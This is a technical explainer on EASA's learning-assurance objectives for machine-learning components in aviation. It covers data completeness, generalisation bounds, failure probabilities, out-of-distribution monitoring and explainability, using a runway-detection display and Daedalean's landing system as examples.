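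Counting cells becomes impractical as the ODD grows. Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰ cells, or almost 9.8 million, so 60,000 images would leave more than 99% of them empty. EASA, citing the research project MLEAP, says developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and much expert judgement.

Data are representative if they follow the same distribution as the conditions in operation, which is different from being complete. If 2% of real approaches are to wet runways at dusk, a data set with 500 images in every cell would be complete but not representative, because one image in eight would show these conditions. A representative set of 60,000 images would contain about 1,200 of them, but these could all come from one airport. Standard statistical tests can compare the distributions of simple parameters such as altitude or brightness. Images are harder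 to compare because nobody can list every possible background.

### Why separate data sets are not enough

DM-06 requires separate data sets for training, validation and testing. For safety-related applications, no example in the test set may appear in the training or validation set. EASA prefers real data for the test set but accepts synthetic data where needed, for example for conditions beyond the flight envelope.

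This separation does not reveal the missing images. The company divided the data after the cleaning program had run, so all three sets lack wet runways at dusk. A model that finds 99.5% of runways in all other conditions will therefore score 99.5% on the test, even if it misses every wet runway at dusk.

Even with a representative test set, an overall average could hide poor performance in a rare condition. If the model finds 99.5% of most runways but only 60% of wet runways at dusk, which make up 2% of the test set, the overall result is 0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 98.7%. A developer who required 98% overall would accept the model. The ODD lets the developer set and check a requirement for each condition instead.

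### Choosing and training the model

Under LM-02, the developer states the chosen model and learning algorithm, the expected performance and the acceptable error. The developer must also document how the cost function relates to the performance measure. In the example, training might minimise the average error over all pixels, while the pilot needs accurate runway corners. The average error could fall steadily while the accuracy of the corners hardly improves.

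LM-07 concerns the balance between bias and variance. A model has high bias if it is too simple to capture the pattern, and a model family has high variance if small changes in the training data produce very different models. The developer compares candidates on the validation data and has to show that the training process is reproducible. EASA allows a simpler model with slightly more bias if it meets the requirements, since simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain. The developer also has to confirm that the system can't continue learning in service.

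### Generalisation, stability and robustness

The trained model then has to pass tests for three properties that are easy to confuse.

**Generalisation** is performance on new data from the intended conditions. The developer measures it on the test set (LM-09). The developer must also provide and check numerical bounds on how far performance in operation could differ from performance in development (LM-04 and LM-14).

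**Stability** has two meanings in EASA's objectives. A learning algorithm is stable if it produces a similar model after small changes in the training data or a different random starting point (LM-11). A trained model is stable if small disturbances in its input cause only small changes in its output (LM-12). In the notation introduced earlier, for an image x and a slightly disturbed copy x′:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ)‖ < ε

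The developer might choose δ to match the camera's noise and set ε to a two-pixel shift in the position of a runway corner. Stability alone does not show that a model is good, because a model that always marks a runway in the centre of the image is perfectly stable but has no practical use.

**Robustness** is acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions (LM-13). Test cases include rare conditions within the ODD, such as fog, and inputs from outside it, such as a motorway that resembles a runway. Testers also design adversarial cases to disrupt the model, without deriving them from any requirement. EASA considers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, promising but limited to local evaluations. For example, they might prove that no small disturbance of one image moves the corners by more than two pixels, but not that this holds for every image in the ODD.

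Stability and robustness overlap, as EASA lists edge and corner cases under both. One way to separate them is to run two checks on the same foggy image. The tester adds noise and measures how far the marked corners move to assess stability, and checks whether the corners were close enough to the real ones before the noise was added to assess robustness.

If a test fails, the developer may have to return to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that doing so can invalidate the test set. A developer who changes the model in response to test results has in effect used the test data for development. The developer may then need new test data.

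### From trained model to installed model

The developer next converts the trained model into the installed one, which EASA calls the inference model. The conversion includes freezing the parameters, removing parts used only in training, changing the file format and compiling the result for the target computer. The developer has to identify each transformation and check its effects (IMP-04).

EASA places optimisations that affect a model's behaviour, such as pruning parts of a neural network, in the training phase, where the developer has to verify the result (LM-06). Other optimisations can wait for implementation. EASA's examples of the two kinds overlap, however. It lists quantisation, which stores numbers with less precision, under training, and the choice of fixed-point arithmetic, which can have a similar effect, under implementation. The developer may have to measure a change's effect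 before knowing which objective applies.

Even a tiny difference between the trained and installed models can change what the display shows. Suppose the display shows a runway only if the model's confidence score is at least 0.80. For one faint runway, the trained model produces a score of 0.803 and the installed model 0.797. The difference is within a tolerance of 0.01, but the runway disappears from the display. This is one reason to repeat the performance test on the installed model (IMP-08) as well as comparing its outputs with the trained model's. The developer also repeats the stability and robustness checks (IMP-09 and IMP-10).

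At this stage, conventional assurance applies to the software and much of the hardware (IMP-05). Existing guidance doesn't cover graphics processors and other AI accelerators well, partly because their timing can be hard to predict. For IMP-11, the developer tests the constituent on its target computer, then in its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors. For instance, the second test could reveal that the real camera delivers its colour channels in a different order from the one used in the training images.

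### Checking the checks

Three further objectives concern the verification work itself. Under DM-08, the developer reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test data cover all of it. LM-16 and IMP-12 address whether the tests on the trained model and on the finished constituent are complete, including whether they test performance for all pairs of ODD parameters.

Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and with five bands per parameter there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to check, compared with 9.8 million complete cells. Since "wet" and "dusk" form a pair, this check would expose the gap in the example even if the company had missed it earlier. It could miss a problem that appears only on wet runways at dusk with the runway lights off, because that problem involves three parameters.

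### The ODD as a substitute for traceability

The low-fuel alert has a chain of links through its code, but the runway model's links run from a requirement to ODD parameters, then to the images that cover their ranges and the test results for those images. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 3 calls the OD and ODD a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can show that the system produced an output within declared limits, but not which rule produced it.

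A reviewer can check that every listed condition has data and tests, but can't search a neural network's parameters for unwanted functions. If every training image shows a runway with approach lights, the model may have learned to find the lights rather than the runway. It would then perform well across the listed conditions until it was given an image of a runway without those lights. EASA relies partly on development explainability to uncover such behaviour.

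A condition missing from the ODD is a more serious problem. If the engineers had never listed the state of the runway surface as a parameter, the cells for dusk would be full of images of dry runways, and both the cell count and the pair check would pass. In service, a monitor would leave the display on when the runway was wet, because distance, brightness and sun elevation would all be within their ranges.

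The expert review under DA-07 might still reveal the omission, especially if it includes a pilot who has landed on wet runways at dusk. A tester might also try an image of such a runway as an adverse case. The system can also use a detector that compares each new image with the training data and doesn't depend on a list of named conditions. Valentin, Bruvik and Schlichting (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, developed a related method for a model that locates points on a runway. They split the model's internal representation of each image patch into simpler components that people can interpret, and used the result to detect images outside the model's scope during operation. They describe the technical means of providing such evidence for neural networks as an open problem.

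Conventional development has the same basic weakness. The engineers in the earlier example forgot that the fuel tank could feed a second engine. But once someone points out the second engine, an engineer can work out from the code what the alert will do, whereas the only way to learn how the model responds to wet runways at dusk is to test it. The ODD can therefore replace traceability as evidence that the developer covered the known conditions, but it provides little protection against unknown ones.

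Developers also have little guidance on finding the right parameters. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use, and they propose a procedure partly adapted from self-driving cars. Developers first build a hierarchy of everything in the environment that could affect the system, then state which conditions they include or exclude. For a collision-avoidance system, this produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts. But Werner and colleagues stress that an OD is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute, and developers who use a hierarchy are less likely to omit one but can't prove that they haven't. Werner and colleagues also consider a single list for all of aviation infeasible.

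### A case where every answer is known

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies the W-shaped process to a problem without most of these difficulties. It uses simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, a new generation of airborne collision-avoidance systems. ACAS X looks up its advice in precomputed tables that are too large for the memory of current avionics. A neural network can store nearly the same information in much less space, but it makes mistakes.

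The solution is a "safety net", a small table of the cases the network gets wrong. It was built by running the trained networks on every point of the original table's grid and storing the correct answer wherever a network's answer differed from the table's. In operation, the system checks this smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
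|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and table of errors | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A purely table-based ACAS X would need at least 4 GiB, but the comparison favors the new systems because they cover only a reduced version of the problem. For example, the horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots.

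Christensen and colleagues used the whole data set for training, validation and testing, although DM-06 calls for separate sets. Their reason is sound for the grid, since a separate test set estimates performance on unseen inputs and the grid has none. But EASA has not written an exception for this. The closest case in Issue 2 is the surrogate model, a fast learned substitute for a slower, more accurate simulation. Its test data may come entirely from the simulation, but EASA still applies the general learning objectives.

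The guarantee also covers only the grid points. The horizontal system has 41 values for each angle, or roughly one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. Real aircraft are almost always between grid points, and the system rounds their position to the nearest one. The original implementations interpolate between neighbouring points, so the two systems can give different advice even though they agree at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work.

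The method can't transfer directly to the runway camera, because no table lists the correct answer for every possible image. Even for collision avoidance, the team found EASA's process insufficient on its own and used an extended version with more continuous development and operation.

### Reused and off-the-shelf models

Many developers will start from a model that someone else has trained. Under RU-01, they first have to compare its intended behaviour, ODD, performance and documentation with the needs of the new application. They also have to identify functions they don't need and prepare to deactivate them (RU-03).

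For an off-the-shelf model, EASA lets the developer rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives. If the documentation is insufficient, the developer must meet those objectives directly. The developer also prepares a test data set and uses it to verify the model, or the installed version if the supplier delivers the model ready to run.

Learning assurance can be hard to apply to an off-the-shelf model, such as a runway detector. If the supplier trained it on photographs from the internet and kept no list of them, the developer can't show that the test images weren't among them. Deactivating unused functions is also less straightforward than in ordinary software. If the model can recognise eighty kinds of object, the developer can suppress the outputs for everything except runways, but the parameters behind those outputs may also help the model recognise runways.

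In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained model and trains it further for a new task, often keeping the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and colours. Nearly all the data and learning objectives then apply again. According to EASA, using a function approved for one airport at another requires new data for the changed ODD and new verification. Moving the same model to a different computer requires repeating the implementation work, but no new data or training.

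### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and language models

Issue 2 applies to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, for which fewer methods are mature. In unsupervised learning, only the test set needs labels, and the ODD is harder to describe because engineers have no labels to help them identify its parameters. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft industry standard for learning assurance whose first issue covers only supervised models that don't adapt in service.

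Proposed Issue 3 keeps the W-shaped process, but according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, its first half now manages scenarios and knowledge as well as data. In reinforcement learning, the practice environment largely replaces labelled examples. If a program learned to taxi in a simulator where wet surfaces were as grippy as dry ones, the simulator would have the same kind of gap as the runway images. Counting rain scenarios would not reveal the gap, because the error would be in the simulated physics.

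For symbolic AI, EASA proposes a parallel form of assurance that checks whether the knowledge base is correct and complete. This differs from reviewing an ordinary rule-based program because a reasoning engine derives new conclusions from the stored knowledge. People can read each entry, but two correct entries can still combine to produce a conclusion nobody intended.

The draft's new numbering gives some idea of how widely the objectives apply across AI techniques. Christensen and colleagues report that each number begins with letters for the technology, presumably S for supervised, U for unsupervised, R for reinforcement learning and K for knowledge-based AI. The completeness check on the trained model becomes SUR-DA-14, and the one on the finished constituent becomes SURK-DA-15. If that reading is right, the second check applies to all four techniques, and the first to all but knowledge-based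 AI, which has no trained model to check.

The draft would also allow off-the-shelf large language models, subject to strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of their performance. The weakest parts of the process will be hard to apply to these models, because suppliers rarely document the training data in full and the range of possible inputs is far harder to divide into cells than the view from a cockpit camera. A developer could limit the model to a narrow task, such as extracting a radio frequency from a transcript, and test it thoroughly on that task. The evidence would then support using the model only for that task.

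## From test results to a failure probability

By the end of learning assurance, the company developing the runway display knows how often its model was wrong on the test images, but the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety need the probability that the display misleads a pilot in flight. In Issue 2, EASA connects the two through SA-01, which calls for a safety assessment that accounts for the machine learning, and LM-04, the objective on numerical bounds for generalisation.

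### Why a frozen model can have a failure rate

Software has no failure rate in the usual sense, and a frozen model is software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that such a model can still have a failure probability because the images vary. Pai defines it as the long-run share of wrong answers when inputs arrive as they would in service:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

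The failure probability depends on the operating conditions as well as the model. Suppose a model fails on half of all snowy images and on no others. Its failure probability is 0.5% where 1% of images show snow, and 10% where 20% do.

The same definition would work for conventional software, where engineers correct the coding mistakes they find. But nobody expects to remove every error from a model that interprets images, so the developer has to estimate how often the remaining errors will occur.

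### From failure modes to a margin

EASA suggests a procedure that starts with the ways the AI constituent can fail. The runway display could miss a runway, mark something else as a runway, or put the corners in the wrong place. Each failure mode needs its own metric. Recall, the share of real runways that the model finds, measures how often it misses one. Precision, the share of its detections that are real runways, measures how often it marks something else. For the corners, the developer could count the images in which a corner is more than ten pixels off.

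The developer then converts each metric into a probability. EASA distinguishes the in-sample error, E_in, which the developer measures during development, from the out-of-sample error, E_out, which the model will have in operation. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

G = |E_out − E_in|

Nobody can measure E_out in advance, so the developer finds an upper bound for the gap and adds it to the measured error rate as a margin. If the model misplaces a corner in 0.5% of images and the gap is at most 0.48 percentage points, the safety assessment uses 0.98%. If the margin is too large to meet the safety requirement, the developer goes back and constrains the learning process further or changes the system's architecture.

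Next, the developer works out how post-processing changes the failure probability and studies the parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated. EASA admits in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is still "challenging".

### Two ways to bound the gap

A generalisation bound is itself a statement about probability. The developer chooses a tolerance ε for the gap and a small probability δ that the bound fails, then shows that

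P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

One kind of bound uses the complexity of the model family. EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of examples that models in the family could label in every possible way, so a more flexible family has a higher one. For a VC dimension d and N training examples, the bound is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

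With d = 1 million and N = 10 million, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, so the bound is useless for a safety assessment. Reducing the bound to half a point would take more than 500 billion examples. It is so loose because it has to hold for every model in the family that training could have produced, including very bad ones. EASA reports that such bounds are often too large for large neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data.

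The other kind of bound applies to a single model, after training has fixed it. If the developer tests the model on n independent examples drawn from the conditions of use, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(true error > test error + e) ≤ exp(−2ne²)

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.01, so e = √(ln 100 / 2n). With n = 100,000, this is √(4.605 / 200,000) = 0.0048, or about half a percentage point. This margin doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model. A small margin requires a large test set that the developer can't use for training, and halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

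The bound no longer holds in this form if the developer uses the test results to choose the model. If the developer picks the best of 100 finished models on the same test set, the chance of a misleading result can be 100 times greater, and the margin grows from 0.48 to 0.68 points. Repeatedly revising a model in response to its test errors is worse, because it is hard to count how many models the developer has in effect tried.

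According to Christensen and colleagues, Proposed Issue 3 divides LM-04 into two objectives, one for a bound established before testing and one for a bound established after it. They consider complexity bounds still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks. The division at least makes clear that test results are evidence for the second.

If the set of inputs is small enough to test in full, the developer needs no statistical bound. The safety net that Christensen and colleagues built for collision avoidance covers every point on its grid. They estimate that the full range of conditions for the horizontal system would need about 1.2 billion grid points in each part of the table. They measured roughly 20 microseconds per input on a workstation, so running a network on every point in one part would take about seven hours.

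Testing every possible image is impossible for a system that takes camera images as input. Daedalean's landing system uses images of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour channels. At 256 levels per channel, the number of possible images has almost 1.9 million digits.

### When a test finds no failures

A margin of half a percentage point is far too wide for the targets in a safety assessment. A failure probability of 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23 billion examples for a margin that small. It requires so many because it covers every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance affects the test result most.

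For very rare failures, a more direct calculation works better. If each case fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300,000 independent cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000. If one case fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000 cases. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million cases without a failure.

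### Images, approaches and flight hours

Safety targets generally limit failures per flight hour, while test results measure errors per image. To convert between them, the developer has to know how often the system runs and how many image errors amount to a dangerous failure.

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second during a two-minute approach, or 1,200 images. If the model is wrong on 1 image in 100,000, it will be wrong on about 1,200 images in 100,000 approaches. Those errors could be spread over 1,200 approaches, with the display wrong for a tenth of a second in each, or they could all occur in one approach, with the display wrong from beginning to end. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to endanger anyone.

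The failure rate per flight hour also depends on how many approaches the aircraft makes per hour. If dangerous guidance occurs on 1 approach in 100,000, an aircraft that makes one approach in a four-hour flight has a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. A training aircraft that makes six approaches an hour has a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Video also makes a test set look larger than it is. At ten images a second, 300,000 images are only about eight hours of video, or 250 approaches. Neighbouring images show nearly the same scene, so a model that gets one right will usually get the next one right. If the approaches are independent but the images within each one are not, the developer has 250 cases, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% per approach. That limit may be too low if the company filmed all 250 approaches at the same few airports.

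### Post-processing and a missed sign

Post-processing can turn a high error per image into a low error for the whole system. Pai calculates this effect for an emergency braking system that warns the crew when its camera recognises a No Entry sign during taxiing. An earlier safety assessment classified a missing warning as minor and allowed the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Dividing this by the average of two signs per flight gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

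The detector has time to examine 12 images of a sign. Conventional software then confirms the sign if the model found it in at least six of them, so the warning fails after seven or more misses. If misses are independent and each has probability p,

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. The system would reach its limit at about p = 0.124. In other words, the model can miss one image in ten and the system will still meet its target.

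Pai then calculates that reliably distinguishing a miss rate of 0.1 from one of 0.124 would take 26,393 independent test images. This assumes a tolerance of half the difference, e = 0.012, and a 0.1% chance that the bound fails. The calculation uses a stricter form of Hoeffding's inequality that covers errors in both directions.

Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, since they come from one camera approaching one sign. At the extreme, the model would either recognise a particular sign in all 12 images or miss it in all of them. A miss rate of 10% per image would then leave the crew without a warning at 10% of signs, 500 times the allowance. Pai uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, and says the developer has to verify the finished system on realistic sequences.

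This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the verification much harder. By the rule of three, showing a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation requires about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed warning. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and notes that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Daedalean's visual landing system

EASA developed many of these ideas with Daedalean, the Swiss company whose landing system appears in the classification examples. Their first joint report, from 2020, introduced the W-shaped process, and EASA describes the report as a first major step in defining learning assurance. A second report followed in 2021. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) is an updated version of the second report, with an appendix on whether graphics processors can comply with aviation rules.

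The landing system is for small aircraft flying by day in good visibility. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the neural network's output and smooths the result over time.

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) analysed the system's possible failures for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They considered its use to advise a pilot and, only as an example, to land the aircraft without one.

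| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost, no alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, no alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| DAL for guidance and monitoring | C | A |

Failures in advisory use are classified as major at worst because the analysis assumes that the pilot will look out of the window, notice the error and correct the approach. An autonomous system has no such check unless its designers add an independent monitor.

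EASA is more cautious in its own version of the case, where the advisory system can contribute to failures rated as high as hazardous. For large aeroplanes, moving from major to hazardous tightens the target failure probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. It also raises the DAL from C to B, which is above the limit EASA initially sets for learned components.

The system's requirements also use several units. Balduzzi and colleagues propose limits on false detections per flight hour, the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds, and the probability that the output stays marked as valid when the guidance error is too large. The last of these failures matters most because the pilot receives wrong guidance without a warning.

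Daedalean tested the system in Florida in March 2021 with FAA researchers present. A Cessna 182 made 18 approaches over two flights. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the causes of its failures. The system found one runway from almost 5 km away, even though that runway was not in its training data, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*.

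These tests show that the system can work, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even 18 independent approaches without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 15% per approach, with 95% confidence. The remaining evidence has to come from the larger image data sets and from analysis of the complete system.

Several features of the development strengthen that argument. Daedalean divided its data by runway and by landing so that the test would include runways the model had never seen. A separate group created the test set, and nobody labelled its images until the test phase. For LM-04, the company combined bounds from testing with bounds from model complexity. Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how long the network's errors stay correlated over time. If a typical error persists for 50 images, 300,000 images provide about as much evidence as 6,000 independent ones.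 A filter that combines successive position estimates can smooth out brief errors but not one that lasts for the whole approach.

### What an average can hide

The main objection to all these calculations is that they use average error, while accidents tend to come from rare conditions in which errors cluster. EASA notes that in-sample and out-of-sample errors are averages and asks developers to take this into account.

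A neural network that Daedalean trained to detect aircraft shows how such a cluster can arise. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that the network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A network with this weakness could misidentify one cone after another, but a test set without cones would not reveal the problem.

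Aleatory uncertainty, one of two kinds that EASA distinguishes, is randomness in the data, such as camera noise or small differences in where people mark the runway corners. It affects test images as well as images in service, so the error measured on a representative test set already includes it. EASA expects developers to reduce it as far as practical and assess what remains at the level of the whole system.

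Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training data leave out part of the ODD or the ODD itself is incomplete. More data can reduce it. The missing images of wet runways at dusk were a gap of this kind, and a margin based on the measured error would not have covered it. EASA relies on the learning assurance objectives to address epistemic uncertainty, so the calculated probability is only as reliable as the engineers' description of the operating conditions.

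Developers can calculate a separate error for each condition, as EASA suggests when it asks them to identify regions of the ODD with high errors. This takes far more data. If wet runways at dusk make up 2% of a test set of 100,000 independent images, only 2,000 images show that condition. The 99% margin for it is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for the full test set.

EASA commissioned research on these problems through MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. EASA reports that Airbus Protect, the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete ways to comply with the learning assurance objectives. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* divides the technical work into data completeness and representativeness, generalisation guarantees, and model robustness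 and stability.

Issue 2 includes three of the project's methods for examining data:

- A graph-based analysis follows combinations of features through the data set and shows which combinations account for most of the examples. It could reveal that half the runway images show a dry runway at noon.
- An entropy-based analysis measures how varied the examples are and can identify regions so complex that they probably need more data.
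- A similarity analysis compares individual examples across data sets, for instance to check whether the test images resemble the training images.

These methods can expose imbalances in data the developer already has, but they can't add conditions that nobody thought to record. EASA had hoped MLEAP's work on generalisation would help refine its guidance on LM-04 and LM-14. Two years after the project's final report, Christensen and colleagues still describe complexity bounds as too loose for large networks.

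### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar conditions in flight. Under SA-01, EASA expects the system to monitor whether inputs are outside the ODD of the AI constituent or the OD of the whole system, and to remain safe if they are. For a few simple measurements, such as altitude and speed, the monitor can compare each value with its permitted range. Images need a more complex method, because an image with normal brightness and contrast can still show something unlike anything in the model's training data.

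EASA and Daedalean used an out-of-distribution detector, a function that estimates how likely an input is to come from the same distribution as the development data. It should give high values for familiar data and low values for unfamiliar data. The developer can test both properties without labelling runway corners, since the test only requires knowing which images are familiar. The landing system switches off its outputs when the detector finds an unfamiliar image or when the estimated uncertainty is high.

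The detector also makes mistakes. Suppose an aircraft meets unfamiliar conditions on 1 approach in 1,000 and the detector misses 5% of them. The model then works outside its tested conditions, with no alert, on 1 approach in 20,000. A stricter threshold would catch more of these cases but would also switch off the guidance more often in familiar conditions. Losing guidance is only a minor problem for a pilot who can see the runway, but it is more serious for a system that has to land by itself.

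The developer also can't assume that the detector and the model fail independently. Daedalean's detector used ODIN, a method that calculates its score from a trained network's outputs. If the network's output is as confident for a strange object as for a runway, the score may look normal when the pilot needs an alert.

### Redundancy and service data

The same problem affects duplicate models. Suppose two networks each give wrong guidance on 1 approach in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 approach in a million, but if the second network shares 10% of the first's errors, both will be wrong on 1 in 10,000. Networks that learned from the same images may well share errors, and EASA asks developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. A radio-based landing aid or satellite positioning is a better cross-check, because wet tarmac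 and low sun do not affect it as they do a camera.

Operators can gather more evidence from a system in service than any test campaign could provide. In the landing case, EASA suggests comparing the system's outputs with satellite positioning and, where available, the instrument landing system, and recording discrepancies that the imprecision of those two references can't explain. The recorded inputs can also show whether the conditions in service match the assumptions behind the original test set.

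A fleet of 200 aircraft that each make 300 approaches a year would complete 300,000 approaches in five years. If none produced dangerous guidance, and if the approaches were independent, the operators could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 per approach. Passengers and crews would be exposed to the risk during those years, so collecting this evidence is easiest to justify while the system only advises a pilot who can see the runway.

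The count applies to one version of the model in one set of conditions. If the developer retrains the model after three years, the new version may fail on images the old one handled correctly, so the earlier approaches no longer directly measure its failure rate. The developer can run the new model on the old recordings, but only if the operators kept the images. EASA allows a system to save storage by recording only its outputs, or only situations where its output conflicts with other sensors or is highly uncertain.

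## Explainability for the user and for the investigator

EASA uses explainability to meet the needs of both users and investigators. A controller has to accept or reject one piece of advice now, and an error rate from thousands of test cases is little help with that decision. The error rate also can't show investigators why a system gave bad advice before two aircraft came too close. In Issue 2, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

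EASA lists four groups who need explanations of an AI system: developers, certification authorities, end users, and people who analyse the system's behaviour afterwards, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators. All except the end users want a detailed view of the model's inner workings, so EASA groups their needs under development explainability. End users, such as pilots and controllers, need explanations that fit the task they are doing, which EASA calls operational explainability.

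Development explainability applies at every AI level, and its depth depends mainly on how critical the system is. The need for operational explainability depends on the AI level. At Level 1A, EASA considers the existing rules for displays sufficient, and its own objectives for operational explainability begin at Level 1B. At Level 3B there is no end user to inform, though investigators still need to know what happened.

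Relying on existing rules at Level 1A works better in a cockpit than in a control centre. Large aeroplanes must meet CS 25.1302, which requires a flight deck that helps crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. EASA acknowledges that the European rules for air traffic management contain no human-factors requirements for equipment design, and refers developers to non-binding material. A Level 1A tool for controllers is therefore subject to neither a binding display standard nor the new explainability objectives.

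### Explanations for engineers

Under EXP-01, the developer lists everyone who needs explanations, apart from the end users, with their roles and expertise. EXP-02 requires the developer to describe what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. The developer then chooses methods that meet these needs (EXP-03).

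Some methods explain the model as a whole, and others explain a single output. If engineers suspect that the runway model has learned to find approach lights instead of runways, they can search for the images that most strongly activate a part of the network. Rows of bright dots would add to their suspicion. They can also produce a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect one output. If the map highlights the lights but not the tarmac, they can erase the lights from the image and run the model again. If the model no longer detects the runway, it was relying on the lights.

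EASA presents these methods only as illustrations, because they suit networks that process images and the research is still developing. It also treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability, since explaining a model is of little use before anyone has confidence in its performance.

### Confidence and monitoring

EXP-04 requires the system to indicate its confidence in its outputs. Three more objectives require it to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD (EXP-05), whether its outputs are within their performance limits (EXP-06), and whether its confidence is high enough (EXP-07). On the runway display, a very dark image might fail the input check, a runway that jumps sideways between images might fail the output check, and a confidence score of 0.6 might be too low.

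The results of this monitoring go into the recorded data (EXP-08). The end user needs training in how to respond to them (EXP-18) and timely information about unsafe operating conditions (EXP-19). For example, a pilot who sees the runway symbol vanish should already know whether to continue visually or go around.

### Recording for investigators

EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data that explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. EASA distinguishes three uses for these data. The operator checks whether people are using the system safely. The developer looks for deviations from expected behaviour, such as inputs that drift from the assumptions in the ODD. Official investigators, the only group of the three that needs a recorder that survives a crash, reconstruct accidents and serious incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

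Recording has to begin by the time the system starts operating and continue until the system stops. After an accident, investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, identify unexpected behaviour, and see when cooperation between the end user and the system deteriorated. This may require voice recordings or images of the end user's workstation. On an aircraft, the memory also has to keep its data for a long time without power, and investigators need a way to find the memory and tools to decode the data.

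If a model is frozen, investigators who have the recorded inputs and the same version of the system can usually reproduce its outputs. They can then change the inputs one at a time, for instance by removing glare from an image, to find out what caused an error.

This works only if someone kept the inputs. At the resolution of Daedalean's landing system, the 1,200 uncompressed images from a two-minute approach would total about 0.94 gigabytes. Compression would save space, but it could change an image enough to move a confidence score across the threshold and hide the fault. Recording only the outputs may be enough to monitor trends, but investigators could not reproduce the failure from them.

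Investigators also need to know what the user saw. If a controller had set the system to show short explanations, the full reasons stored in its memory would overstate what that controller knew.

### One conflict at three AI levels

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet while another climbs from 29,000 to 37,000 feet. Their tracks will cross in four minutes, and the controller has to keep them 1,000 feet apart vertically at that point. The system predicts that the second aircraft will climb at 1,200 feet per minute. At that rate, it would be at 33,800 feet when the tracks cross, only 800 feet above the first.

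**At Level 1A**, the system displays this prediction, and the controller decides whether to act and how. The most useful addition is the prediction's uncertainty. If the climb rate could be from 1,000 to 1,400 feet per minute, the aircraft could be between 33,000 and 34,600 feet at the crossing. The controller doesn't need to know how the model weighed the aircraft's type against the wind.

**At Level 1B**, the system recommends stopping the climb at 32,000 feet until the other aircraft has passed. The controller now has to judge a solution they didn't devise and compare it with alternatives, such as turning one of the aircraft. If the system has missed a third aircraft approaching at 32,000 feet, its recommendation creates a new conflict. A display of the aircraft the system considered would show the controller that the third one was missing.

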